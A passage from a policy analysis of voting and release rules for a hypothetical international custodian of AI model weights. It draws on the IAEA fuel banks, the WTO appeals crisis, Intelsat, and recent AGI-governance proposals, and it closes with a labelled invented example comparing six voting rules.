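Russia has promised to deliver the uranium but owns it until it reaches the port. If Russia refused an export licence, the agreement would entitle the IAEA only to consultations, with no tribunal. Russia can also end the agreement with one year's notice. The reserve therefore protects well against a Western cut-off but much less well against a Russian one.

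The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, so the host country cannot simply keep it. But Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. A custodian of model weights would not depend on rail transport, but whoever hosts its data centres could still turn off the power.

In March 2011 the Board approved a third arrangement, proposed by Britain, that needs no stockpile. Under this "enrichment bond", a supplier government promises in advance not to stop its companies from exporting to a particular country. If the Director General certifies that the country meets the agreed conditions, the supplier must issue the export licences. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier that broke the promise, but everyone would see that it had overruled the agency's finding.

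A bond like this would address what happened to Fable 5, because the American order of June 2026 was an export control. Producer states could promise not to restrict a model already in use abroad as long as the custodian's head certified that users there were following the rules. Such a promise would cost much less than building a second set of data centres, but a government that thought its security was at stake would probably break it.

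### Why developing countries objected

The fuel bank was meant to help countries without enrichment plants, yet many of them opposed it. The G-77, a large group of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the IAEA, set out its objections when the Board discussed the proposals in June 2009 (G-77, 2009).

The G-77 mainly feared that its members would lose the right to enrich uranium. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and some early fuel bank proposals would have supplied only countries that gave up enrichment. The G-77 suspected that the real aim was to keep the technology among those who already had it.

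The G-77 also distrusted the conditions for releasing fuel. A supplier could claim it had stopped deliveries for commercial reasons, which would rule out a release, or try to block the request inside the agency. In its safeguards reports, the agency sometimes relied on allegations or asked states to do more than the law required, so the group did not accept an open report as grounds for refusing a request.

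Its practical objection was that a reactor cannot burn uranium hexafluoride. Someone must first turn it into fuel assemblies, whose design usually belongs to the company that built the reactor. Model weights would likewise be useless without suitable chips.

In November the G-77 asked the Board to agree on common principles before considering any single proposal, and to leave the decision to the General Conference, acting by consensus. Requiring consensus would have protected developing countries from a scheme they disliked, but it would also have let any supplier veto a scheme those countries wanted.

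Russia asked for a vote anyway. The IAEA (2009) announced that the Board had adopted the Angarsk resolution by vote, but didn't give the count. The vote counts come from diplomats' accounts in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* and, for the vote a year later, Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk, 27 November 2009 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
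| IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the Angarsk plan. The G-77 did not vote as a bloc, since China, Peru, Cameroon and several other developing countries supported the plan.

The sponsors used the text to address the main fear. The Angarsk resolution included an assurance that the plan would not affect rights under the treaty. The 2010 document went further, with a promise that no state would have to give up the right to develop a national fuel cycle to receive uranium. The condition about open safeguards issues and the problem of fuel assemblies remained.

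This was enough to end the votes against but not to win the opponents over. Of the eight countries that had voted no, three had left the Board by December 2010, four (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela) abstained, and Pakistan stayed away. Ecuador and Tunisia also abstained. The plan still got five more yes votes than Angarsk had. India and Kenya, which had abstained in 2009, and Azerbaijan, which had been absent, now voted yes, and changes in the Board's membership added a net two. A European diplomat told Horner that the change in membership and a good deal of American lobbying had helped.

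India voted for the fuel bank but said that it hoped to take part as a supplier. It does not qualify to receive the uranium because it opens only some of its reactors to inspection.

The right to train one's own models would be the custodian's equivalent of the right to enrich. Beneficiary states should ask for a clause protecting this right, since producers could otherwise offer access on condition that nobody else tries to catch up.

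### A bank that nobody has used

The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no state had requested uranium from the Kazakh bank since it opened in 2019. The Angarsk reserve appears never to have supplied anyone either.

That is not a failure in itself, because both are reserves of last resort. A supplier may be less inclined to cut off a customer that has another source. But buyers had rarely been unable to get uranium on the market before the bank existed, so the market's record since then cannot show that the bank made a difference. There is also no evidence that any government gave up plans to enrich uranium because of the bank.

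Later events supported the G-77's practical objection. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European countries with Russian-designed reactors wanted to stop buying Russian fuel. They needed finished assemblies that fitted their reactors. The bank had none to offer, so they turned to companies such as Westinghouse.

The decision procedure is also untested, because no Director General has had to approve a request that a powerful government wanted refused. Beneficiary states would use a custodian every day, not only in an emergency, so it would face such a request much sooner.

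### Rulings that the loser cannot block

The WTO's procedure has been used far more. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three experts usually hears the case. Until 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, a panel's report had legal force only if all the members accepted it, including the one that had lost. In 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its restrictions on banana imports, which five Latin American countries had challenged.

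The WTO's founders reversed the consensus rule. A panel's report takes effect unless all the members, including the winner of the case, agree to reject it, and they have never done so. This rule, called reverse consensus, also covers the creation of a panel and permission to retaliate against a member that ignores a ruling.

In Coleman's terms, each member's power to initiate is 1, because its support alone brings a ruling into force. Its power to prevent is 1 / (2ⁿ − 1) for n members, which is practically zero with 166 members. The Plant Treaty's consensus rule reverses these figures. The Seabed Authority's rule for recommended mining plans falls between these two rules.

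The bananas dispute came back under the new rule, and in 1997 the members adopted a ruling against the Europeans, who could no longer block it. The Europeans changed their policy slowly, and the dispute did not formally end until 2012. The WTO leaves enforcement to the winner, which may raise its tariffs on the loser's goods. This works for the United States but hardly at all for a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005 and later got permission to retaliate, but its market is too small for retaliation to hurt the United States.

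A custodian could do better here, because it would already hold the model. If a technical panel found that a state met the release criteria, and the finding took effect by reverse consensus, the staff could switch on access the same day.

### How the United States stopped the appeals

The founders of the WTO knew that automatic rulings would sometimes be wrong, so they added an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. Its reports also took effect by reverse consensus. But WTO members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member could block an appointment.

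In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second four-year term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge whose rulings it disliked. From 2017 the Trump administration refused to let the members start choosing replacements. By October 2018 three judges remained. Two of them finished their terms on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear a new appeal, and the last judge left in November 2020.

Some other governments shared the American officials' complaints. The judges often missed their 90-day deadline, treated their earlier decisions as binding, and, in the American view, invented obligations that no government had accepted, particularly about duties on unfairly cheap imports. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador drafted a compromise that restated the limits on the judges' powers, but the United States did not think it went far enough. The Biden administration kept up the blockade, and by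 early 2025 the United States had refused more than 80 times to let the selection of new judges begin, although 130 members supported a proposal to start it.

The blockade restored the loser's veto, which reverse consensus had abolished. A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a member that loses can block the report for good by appealing to a court with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won its case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did it a month later with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

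In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. More than fifty members now take part, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but the United States and India do not. As of 2026 the Appellate Body's seats are still empty, and members have not agreed to fill them.

### Conditions, appointments and money

Taking release decisions away from the board would remove one veto, but a producer that wanted to refuse a country could still try to do so through the conditions, the people who apply them or the budget. The IAEA's fourth condition shows how a producer could use the conditions this way without changing their text. A custodian could limit this by letting an open complaint block a release for only, say, 90 days. The complaint would then lapse unless a majority of producers and a majority of beneficiaries on the board upheld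 it.

Appointments need a rule for when members cannot agree. If the WTO's judges had stayed in office until the members chose successors, the United States would have gained nothing by blocking appointments. But a government that liked the sitting judges could then have blocked their replacements. A safer rule would fill a vacancy by majority vote, or by lot from an approved list, after three months without consensus.

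The custodian's head would matter even more than a judge, since one person would decide every request. In July 2009, a few months before the Angarsk vote, the IAEA's Board chose Yukiya Amano of Japan as Director General over South Africa's Abdul Minty, whom many developing countries preferred. Amano got 23 votes to 11, with one abstention, and would have missed the required two-thirds majority if the abstaining member had voted against him. Beneficiary states that won fixed release criteria but ignored the choice of the custodian's head would have made a bad bargain. They could also ask for a right to appeal against the head's refusals, with a deadline for a decision.

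The United States also put pressure on the WTO through its budget, holding up the 2020 budget in late 2019 until the other members agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body sharply. The fuel bank is less vulnerable to such pressure, because donors paid for the uranium before the bank opened and a recipient pays to replace what it takes. A custodian of model weights would use up its cash reserve much faster, because computing costs far more than storing uranium.

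Producers can fairly object that fixed release criteria work for low-enriched uranium, which behaves as it did in 1957, but may not work for AI models. A new model may be able to do something nobody foresaw when the criteria were drafted, or its users may find a way round its safeguards, as the US government feared with Fable 5. The head would therefore need the power to pause access to a hosted model immediately. If the pause ended after 30 days unless a majority of each side voted to extend it, producers would have time to repair a fault but would have to persuade some of the beneficiary states before they could turn the pause into a ban.

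## Intelsat, and the AI proposals that borrow its voting rule

The United States has always had a veto at the IMF. At Intelsat, which built and owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites, the United States started with a majority of the votes in 1964 and gave it up less than nine years later. Some proposals for sharing control of advanced AI use Intelsat as a precedent, and the most detailed of them is closer to the 1964 arrangement than to its replacement.

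When Intelsat began, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. Members that couldn't launch satellites could still use the network by building an earth station, much as a beneficiary state would use a model hosted by a custodian. But Intelsat owned its satellites, whereas a custodian would need producers to keep depositing new models. Intelsat also never had to make a decision as hard to reverse as handing over weights, because nobody could copy a satellite.

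### The 1964 arrangement

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts that the US government committed itself to an international satellite system without consulting its allies and under no real pressure from them. It wanted a quick success in the space race and to reach developing countries before they turned to the Soviet Union. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network but had little commercial reason to serve those countries.

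In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the system with other countries. The government decided within a month to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to ask for one vote per country. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

Each Intelsat member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to places like Hawaii and Guam. The United States got 60.1% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone.

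Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could meet that requirement themselves, so Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

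New members could never have more than 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as others joined. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. But 60.1% reduced by 17% is 49.9%, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The cap kept the newcomers weak, but once they had the full 17%, they could have supplied the extra 12.5% without any European help, while Canada, Australia and Japan together would have been down to about 7%.

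A custodian could usefully copy the wording of the 12.5% rule, which requires votes in addition to the largest member's. That requirement protects the other members however large the largest becomes, whereas an ordinary two-thirds threshold stops protecting them once one state's share passes two-thirds.

### What changed in 1973

In return for the American majority, the interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent agreements, which had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union. The talks opened in February 1969, the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

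| | 1964 interim agreements | 1973 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at the start | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors; or all but three of the governors |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Body with equal votes | None | Assembly of Parties |
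| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

Votes on the new Board of Governors were still weighted by each member's use of the satellite system. The board tried for unanimity first. If that failed, Article IX of the agreement let a substantive decision pass with either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of the size of their votes. The four-governor minimum meant that two or three very large users could not pass anything by themselves.

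The second route also weakened the veto. A member with 40% of the votes could always keep a proposal from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 27, the proposal would still pass if 24 governors supported it, so the largest member needed three other governors to block it. The same rule would suit release decisions at a custodian. One producer could not block a release that nearly everybody else supported, but a producer with a serious concern would need to persuade only three other board members.

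Small users could also get onto the board. Five or more from the same region could share a governor, however little they had invested. There could be at most five such governors, and each counted as one governor under both routes.

Each state had one vote in the Assembly, which dealt mainly with general policy and left budgets and contracts to the board. Under Article XVI, if a state broke the agreement, the Assembly could decide, after hearing that state's case, to treat it as having withdrawn. Intelsat therefore used weighted votes to run the business and equal votes to expel a member. Beneficiary states could ask a custodian for the same division.

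Basing votes on use might suit the states that depend on the custodian better than basing votes on money, as the IMF does. Producer states would run their own models at home and might hardly use the custodian, so the states that depended on it most would have the most votes. The gains would go mainly to large users such as India or Brazil, because a small, poor country would use it little. Intelsat's members also had to invest in proportion to their use, so their votes cost them money.

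### What the other members gained, and how long it took

Members outside the United States got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. They could also own their earth stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality.

Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the interim agreements, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969. But the other members waited eight and a half years for the cap on American votes and about fifteen years for COMSAT to stop managing the system.

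The United States seems to have kept its promise partly because it had already got what it wanted. It had used its early majority to choose satellites in geostationary orbit. These stay above one point on the equator and need only simple ground stations, so poorer countries could afford to connect. Everybody also expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and the US negotiators had assumed from the start that the second agreement would be worse for them.

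Developing countries later gained from a rule unrelated to voting, which barred Intelsat from charging some countries more than others for the same service. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. But competition also made rich countries lose interest in the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the private company kept serving countries that relied on it.

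### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill set out his own design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026. He calls it work in progress, believes only tentatively that it is feasible and desirable, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

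The project would build such a system, not just store models built by others. Its members would ban frontier training anywhere else, so it would be the only source of new frontier models for everyone who accepted its terms. It would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them.

Nine countries would be founders. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan matters at least as much, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

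Equity in the project, which carries votes, would be divided like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission and has not attacked a member. It then receives a share of the profits, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and the right to buy API access to some of the project's models. A country that loses its good standing loses all of these benefits, and members stop AI-related trade with it.

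Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, turning away a willing applicant and ruling that a country is no longer in good standing. Setting the budget and the price of API access are not major decisions, so the United States could, on its own, make access too expensive for a poor country.

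MacAskill also wants physical checks on the United States. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These checks protect the other founders well, but if any one founder can use the switches alone, a hospital in Kenya could lose its model because of a quarrel between the United States and Germany.

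### Does the two-thirds rule restrain the United States?

The United States could reach the two-thirds vote needed for a major decision on its own, even with only 52% of the equity. Companies and individuals can buy up to 23% of the equity, but they get no votes. If they buy all of it, the United States holds 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5%.

Voting power could be more lopsided than that, because it is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty appended to MacAskill's note lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get, which suggests that the 10% does not carry votes.

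| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | American share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |

The first two rows also describe the project on its first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23%. The American share drops below two-thirds once countries have bought a little over one point of equity if the 10% carries votes, or more than eleven points if it does not.

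The third row shows the best case for beneficiary states, in which countries have bought everything on offer, the reserved equity carries votes, and all the states outside the founding group vote together. Even then, they have only 33% of the votes and cannot block a two-thirds decision, which takes more than 33.3%.

When the United States can reach two-thirds of the votes alone, the only remaining check on it is that six of the nine founders must also agree. It would need five of the other eight, so any four of them could block it, but none of the eight resembles a typical beneficiary state. The draft treaty omits the founder requirement, so two-thirds of the votes is enough, although MacAskill presumably meant the two texts to match. Under that draft, the United States could by itself release weights, cut off a country or amend the treaty in both of the cases where companies buy the 23%.

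The reserved 10% would give individual countries very little. Half would be divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries outside the founding group were in good standing, with about 7.4 billion people between them, India would get about 1.0% of the equity, Nigeria about 0.2% and Togo about 0.03%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so hardly any would get a seat this way. Even India might not, if equity it had not paid for did not count as investment. The draft treaty has nothing like Intelsat's rule that let small users share a governor.

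Two changes would fix most of this while leaving the American share at 52%. The treaty could count the shares that companies buy as votes against a major decision, or it could require, as in 1964, a fixed share of votes in addition to the American ones. If beneficiary states had to supply part of that extra share, they would have a say in their own suspension.

### Why MacAskill thinks it could happen

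MacAskill thinks the United States would probably dominate AGI without an international project, through its companies, its government or both. On this view, other states that accept a 52% US vote share gain some say over the largest decisions, when the alternative is no say rather than an equal one. At worst, he thinks, a country left outside could lose all power over its future.

The founding group is small because a small group can agree quickly and because these states either already share secrets or can withhold something the United States needs. MacAskill admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only way to get meaningful international control. He imagines a few democracies first forming a coalition to bargain with the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

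He lists several things the United States would gain:

- Other countries would share the cost.
- Foreign researchers, and some American ones, would be more willing to work for a shared project than for a purely American one.
- The project would be first in line for chips, and its members could keep them from rivals.
- Checks by other states would make it harder for any one person or group to seize control of the technology.

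The allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, sell to China, close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on it, or build a rival system. Some states might threaten cyberattacks or war. MacAskill grants that much of this sounds far-fetched today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared being left powerless. Since the project would require so little of the United States, the threats would not have to be very credible.

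The argument also depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity did, the project's main attraction is sharing the cost. If they expect AI to start improving itself extremely fast, they would make much larger sacrifices, and other countries would make more serious threats. MacAskill thinks the second view would make the project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first.

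This argument is reasonable evidence that the allies could get something, but it does not show that they must accept 52% and a two-thirds rule with a loophole. In 1964 the United States was much closer to a technological monopoly than it is in AI, where it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, yet it still agreed to need other members' votes for important decisions. Five months after MacAskill published his note, the Fable 5 order cut off users in all eight of the countries he would make co-founders. The order gives those countries a better reason to bargain hard, but it also suggests that an American government would readily act alone.

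The argument offers beneficiary states much less, because nearly all the leverage it describes belongs to countries with chips, researchers or large markets. MacAskill would share benefits with outsiders partly out of fairness and partly to discourage them from stealing weights or racing ahead unsafely. A country that can do neither can appeal only to fairness. Developing countries had more to offer in the 1960s, when the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for their friendship and needed their votes to reserve radio frequencies for satellites.

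MacAskill's treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's interim terms gave way to fairer ones at a time when everybody expected the leader's advantage to fade. If AGI instead increased the American advantage, the second negotiation could go worse for the other states than the first, as Forethought acknowledges. Beneficiary states would do better if the first treaty included the later terms, such as a cap on the largest member's votes, and the date they would take effect.

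### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a body with a very different purpose. The institute argues that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty would stop the training of more capable models, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing ones.

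An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and choose the head of a technical body that monitors chips and training. At first its only members would be the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In Coleman's terms, each would have a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3. Other states would have no voting power, although the council could invite some to join its debates and see sensitive information.

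Scher and colleagues argue that no halt can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, a description few beneficiary states would meet. Article III, which creates the council, sets no criteria for new members and no number of seats.

A beneficiary state that was friendly with either power would be fairly safe, since that power could veto any new measure against it, but a state that both disliked would have no defence inside the council. Under the draft, the head of the technical body may change certain restrictions at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the council approves it.

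A halt would also change a custodian's position. If nobody could train better models, those the custodian held would not go out of date, and producers could no longer pressure it by refusing to deposit new ones.

### A blueprint without votes

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose thirty or so authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The memo estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. However, 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

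The memo names Intelsat, CERN and Airbus among its precedents, but it does not allocate seats or votes, or set any thresholds. It recommends quick decisions, oversight by the member states and considerable freedom for the appointed managers, and it warns against slow consensus. It leaves the founders to decide such things as whether all members have equal rights to use the models or rights that depend on what each one contributed.

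That is understandable in a memo meant to attract governments, but a poor country could not tell from it whether joining would be worthwhile. If rights depended on contributions, it would get few. The authors project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, so the largest contributors would probably ask for more control.

Beneficiary states could still gain from such a partnership without joining it. Abecassis and colleagues point out that withholding a technology from everyone else would be harder for a group of states with different interests than for a single government. If the partnership deposited its models with a custodian, neither the United States nor China could cut off the supply of new models by withholding its own. But the partnership would depend on American chips for years, so the United States could still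 put pressure on it.

### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these bodies that governments have agreed to set up. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is based in Shanghai. The ministry describes WAICO's aims as international cooperation and the healthy, orderly development of AI for everyone's benefit. These aims are much broader than looking after model weights.

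Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Most of these countries would be beneficiary states at a custodian, and MacAskill's design would put none of them among its founders.

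Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements just before the signing. They found that no established body combined a focus on development with membership open to any sovereign state, whatever its political values. But they gave WAICO one point out of five for how much of the organization had been set up, and noted that nobody had yet settled who would make its decisions or pay for it.

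The July agreement partly settled the first of these. Its Article 5 creates a Council and a Secretariat, as the law professor Magliveras (2026) explains. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the Council makes decisions and can admit observers, while the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

For a country like Togo, the value of membership depends on whether it sits on the Council and how the Council counts votes. With equal votes and a simple majority, the developing countries could outvote China whenever they agreed. Under consensus, either China or Togo could block any decision. If votes were weighted by contribution, China would probably dominate, since it is the host and almost certainly the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier.

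Even equal votes would not oblige China to share its best models. But WAICO could help beneficiary states by giving the United States a rival to worry about, as the Soviet Union was when the United States offered Intelsat to the world. A government invited to join WAICO is more likely to get decent terms from an American-led project, provided the project does not make it choose between them.

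## One imagined custodian under six voting rules

The choice of voting rule would matter as much at a custodian as at WAICO. This section applies six rules to the same disagreement to show how much the results can differ. The members, their votes and their disputes are invented, and the calculations do not predict how real governments would vote.

### Thirty-two members and two disputes

P1 and P2 are the leading producers, and P1 is ahead. Six secondary producers build weaker models and always vote with P1. The other 24 members are beneficiary states.

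P1 has cut one beneficiary state off from the models of P1's companies, and the beneficiary asks the custodian for access to the deposited copy. P2 and all 24 beneficiaries, including the applicant, support the release. P1 and the secondary producers oppose it.

P1 also proposes to suspend another beneficiary, which already has access. The secondary producers support the suspension and the beneficiaries oppose it. P2 could vote either way.

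The custodian could use any of six rules, each a simplified version of one that an existing institution uses.

| Rule | Who votes | What a decision needs | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | All 32 members, with one vote each | 22 votes | OPCW |
| Weighted votes | All 32 members: P1 has 35 votes, P2 has 17, each secondary producer 4, each beneficiary 1 | 70 of 100 votes | IMF |
| Designated seats | A board of 16: P1, P2 and four secondary producers by designation; one secondary producer and nine beneficiaries by election | 9 votes, or 11 if the statute asks for two-thirds | IAEA |
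| Producer majority | A board of 12: P1, P2, five secondary producers and five beneficiaries | 7 votes | BIS |
| Double majority | All 32 members, in two groups | 5 of the 8 producers and 13 of the 24 beneficiaries | Ozone fund |
| Release by default | All 32 members, in two groups | No vote if the state meets published criteria; ending or refusing access takes 5 producers and 13 beneficiaries | IAEA fuel bank, WTO |

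All the thresholds are calculated from the whole membership or board, so a state's abstention hurts a proposal as much as a vote against it.

| Rule | Votes for release | Release | Suspension if P2 opposes it | Suspension if P2 supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 + 24 = 25 | Granted | 7 votes, fails | 8 votes, fails |
| Weighted votes | 17 + 24 = 41 | Refused | 35 + 24 = 59 votes, fails | 59 + 17 = 76 votes, passes |
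| Designated seats, simple majority | 1 + 9 = 10 | Granted | 6 votes, fails | 7 votes, fails |
| Designated seats, two-thirds | 1 + 9 = 10 | Refused | 6 votes, fails | 7 votes, fails |
| Producer majority | 1 + 5 = 6 | Refused | 6 votes, fails | 7 votes, passes |
| Double majority | 1 producer, 24 beneficiaries | Refused | 7 producers, no beneficiaries, fails | 8 producers, no beneficiaries, fails |
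| Release by default | None needed; 7 producers and no beneficiaries vote to stop it | Granted | 7 producers, no beneficiaries, fails | 8 producers, no beneficiaries, fails |

With weighted votes, P1 can veto the release because everyone else together has only 65 votes. If P2 joins P1 and the secondary producers, they can suspend a state even if all 24 beneficiaries object, with six more votes than they need.

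If P1's group and the beneficiaries each vote as a bloc, the producer majority has the same effect as the rule that gives the beneficiaries 24% of the votes, even though they hold 42% of the seats under the producer majority. Under both rules, a proposal passes only if P1's group and either P2 or the beneficiaries support it. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, P1's group has three-fifths of the power, and P2 alone has as much as all the beneficiaries together.

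The 12-member board also ties 6–6 on the release, and on the suspension if P2 opposes it. Here a tie defeats the proposal. If the chair could break ties, as at the BIS, the chair would settle both disputes, so the beneficiaries would need to look closely at how the board picks its chair.

On the 16-member board, the same ten votes are enough for a simple majority but one short of two-thirds. Fifteen of the 24 beneficiaries have no seat at any one time, and the applicant may be among them. If it has a seat but the statute bars it from voting in its own case, the release gets nine votes, exactly enough for a simple majority.

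The double majority protects the existing arrangement, so the state that P1 cut off stays cut off and the state with access keeps it. But if access lapsed each year unless both groups renewed it, P1's group could let it lapse.

### How many beneficiaries would P1 have to win over?

Twenty-four governments are unlikely to all vote the same way under pressure from the leading AI power. The next table shows how many beneficiaries P1 would need on its side to get what it wants.

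| Rule | To stop the release | To suspend if P2 opposes it | To suspend if P2 supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 4 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Weighted votes | None | 11 of 24 | None |
| Designated seats, simple majority | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Designated seats, two-thirds | None | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Producer majority | None | 1 of 5 | None |
| Double majority | None | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
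| Release by default | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With equal votes, the beneficiaries have 24 votes and can grant a release without any producer. But if four of them withhold their votes, the release fails by one vote even with P2's support. P1 could probably find four governments willing to abstain in return for a loan.

Release by default makes this much harder for P1, because thirteen beneficiaries would have to vote openly to deny another beneficiary a model it qualifies for. Abstentions would not help P1.

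The results also depend on the secondary producers voting with P1. If one of them changed sides, the release would pass 7 to 5 on the 12-member board, and it would get the 11 votes it needs on the 16-member board under a two-thirds rule. Under the double majority, four would have to change sides. With weighted votes, the release would fail even if all six changed sides, because P1 would still have its veto.

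Some secondary producers might well change sides. The Fable 5 order cut off America's allies along with everyone else, and a secondary producer that had been cut off in a similar way might not want to help P1 do the same to another country.

### A release that the producers think is dangerous

The producers object to fixed release criteria because a new model may do something nobody foresaw, and that objection applies fully to release by default. Suppose all eight producers discover such a danger after a state has met every criterion, and all vote to stop the release. It goes ahead unless 13 beneficiaries agree with them. The companies that built the model probably understand it best, but their governments could not, on their own, keep it from a state they considered hostile.

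Better drafting would help only a little. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when states should relax an agreed limit on AI training, and notes that conditions everyone can verify tend to measure the real risk less accurately. Companies with money at stake will try to meet the condition whatever its purpose, while opponents may work to keep the limit even after development has become safe. A custodian's release criteria would attract the same behaviour, with applicants preparing for the test and P1 continuing to find reasons why they had failed it.

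A short safety hold might answer part of the objection. Suppose a panel of nine technical experts, not the custodian's head, can impose it. The producers name three, the beneficiaries name three, and both groups have to accept the other three. Any five panelists can delay a release, or pause access that a state already has, for 30 days. The hold then ends unless five producers and 13 beneficiaries vote to extend it.

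If P1 has invented the danger to keep an enemy out, the producers' three nominees need two more votes to impose a hold. If they get them, the applicant waits 30 days and then receives the model, because P1 cannot find 13 beneficiaries to extend the hold. But if the panel could keep imposing new holds, twelve in a row would delay the applicant by about a year. The statute could allow one hold per model and require new evidence and seven votes for another, which would have to include the vote of at least one of the beneficiaries' nominees.

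If the danger is real, the producers have 30 days to repair the model's safeguards. Thirty days may often be enough, since the Fable 5 dispute took 19 days to settle, though that is only one case. If nobody can repair the fault, the release goes ahead unless the producers persuade 13 beneficiaries that they are telling the truth. They might succeed, since a cyberattack or an epidemic could hit the beneficiaries too.

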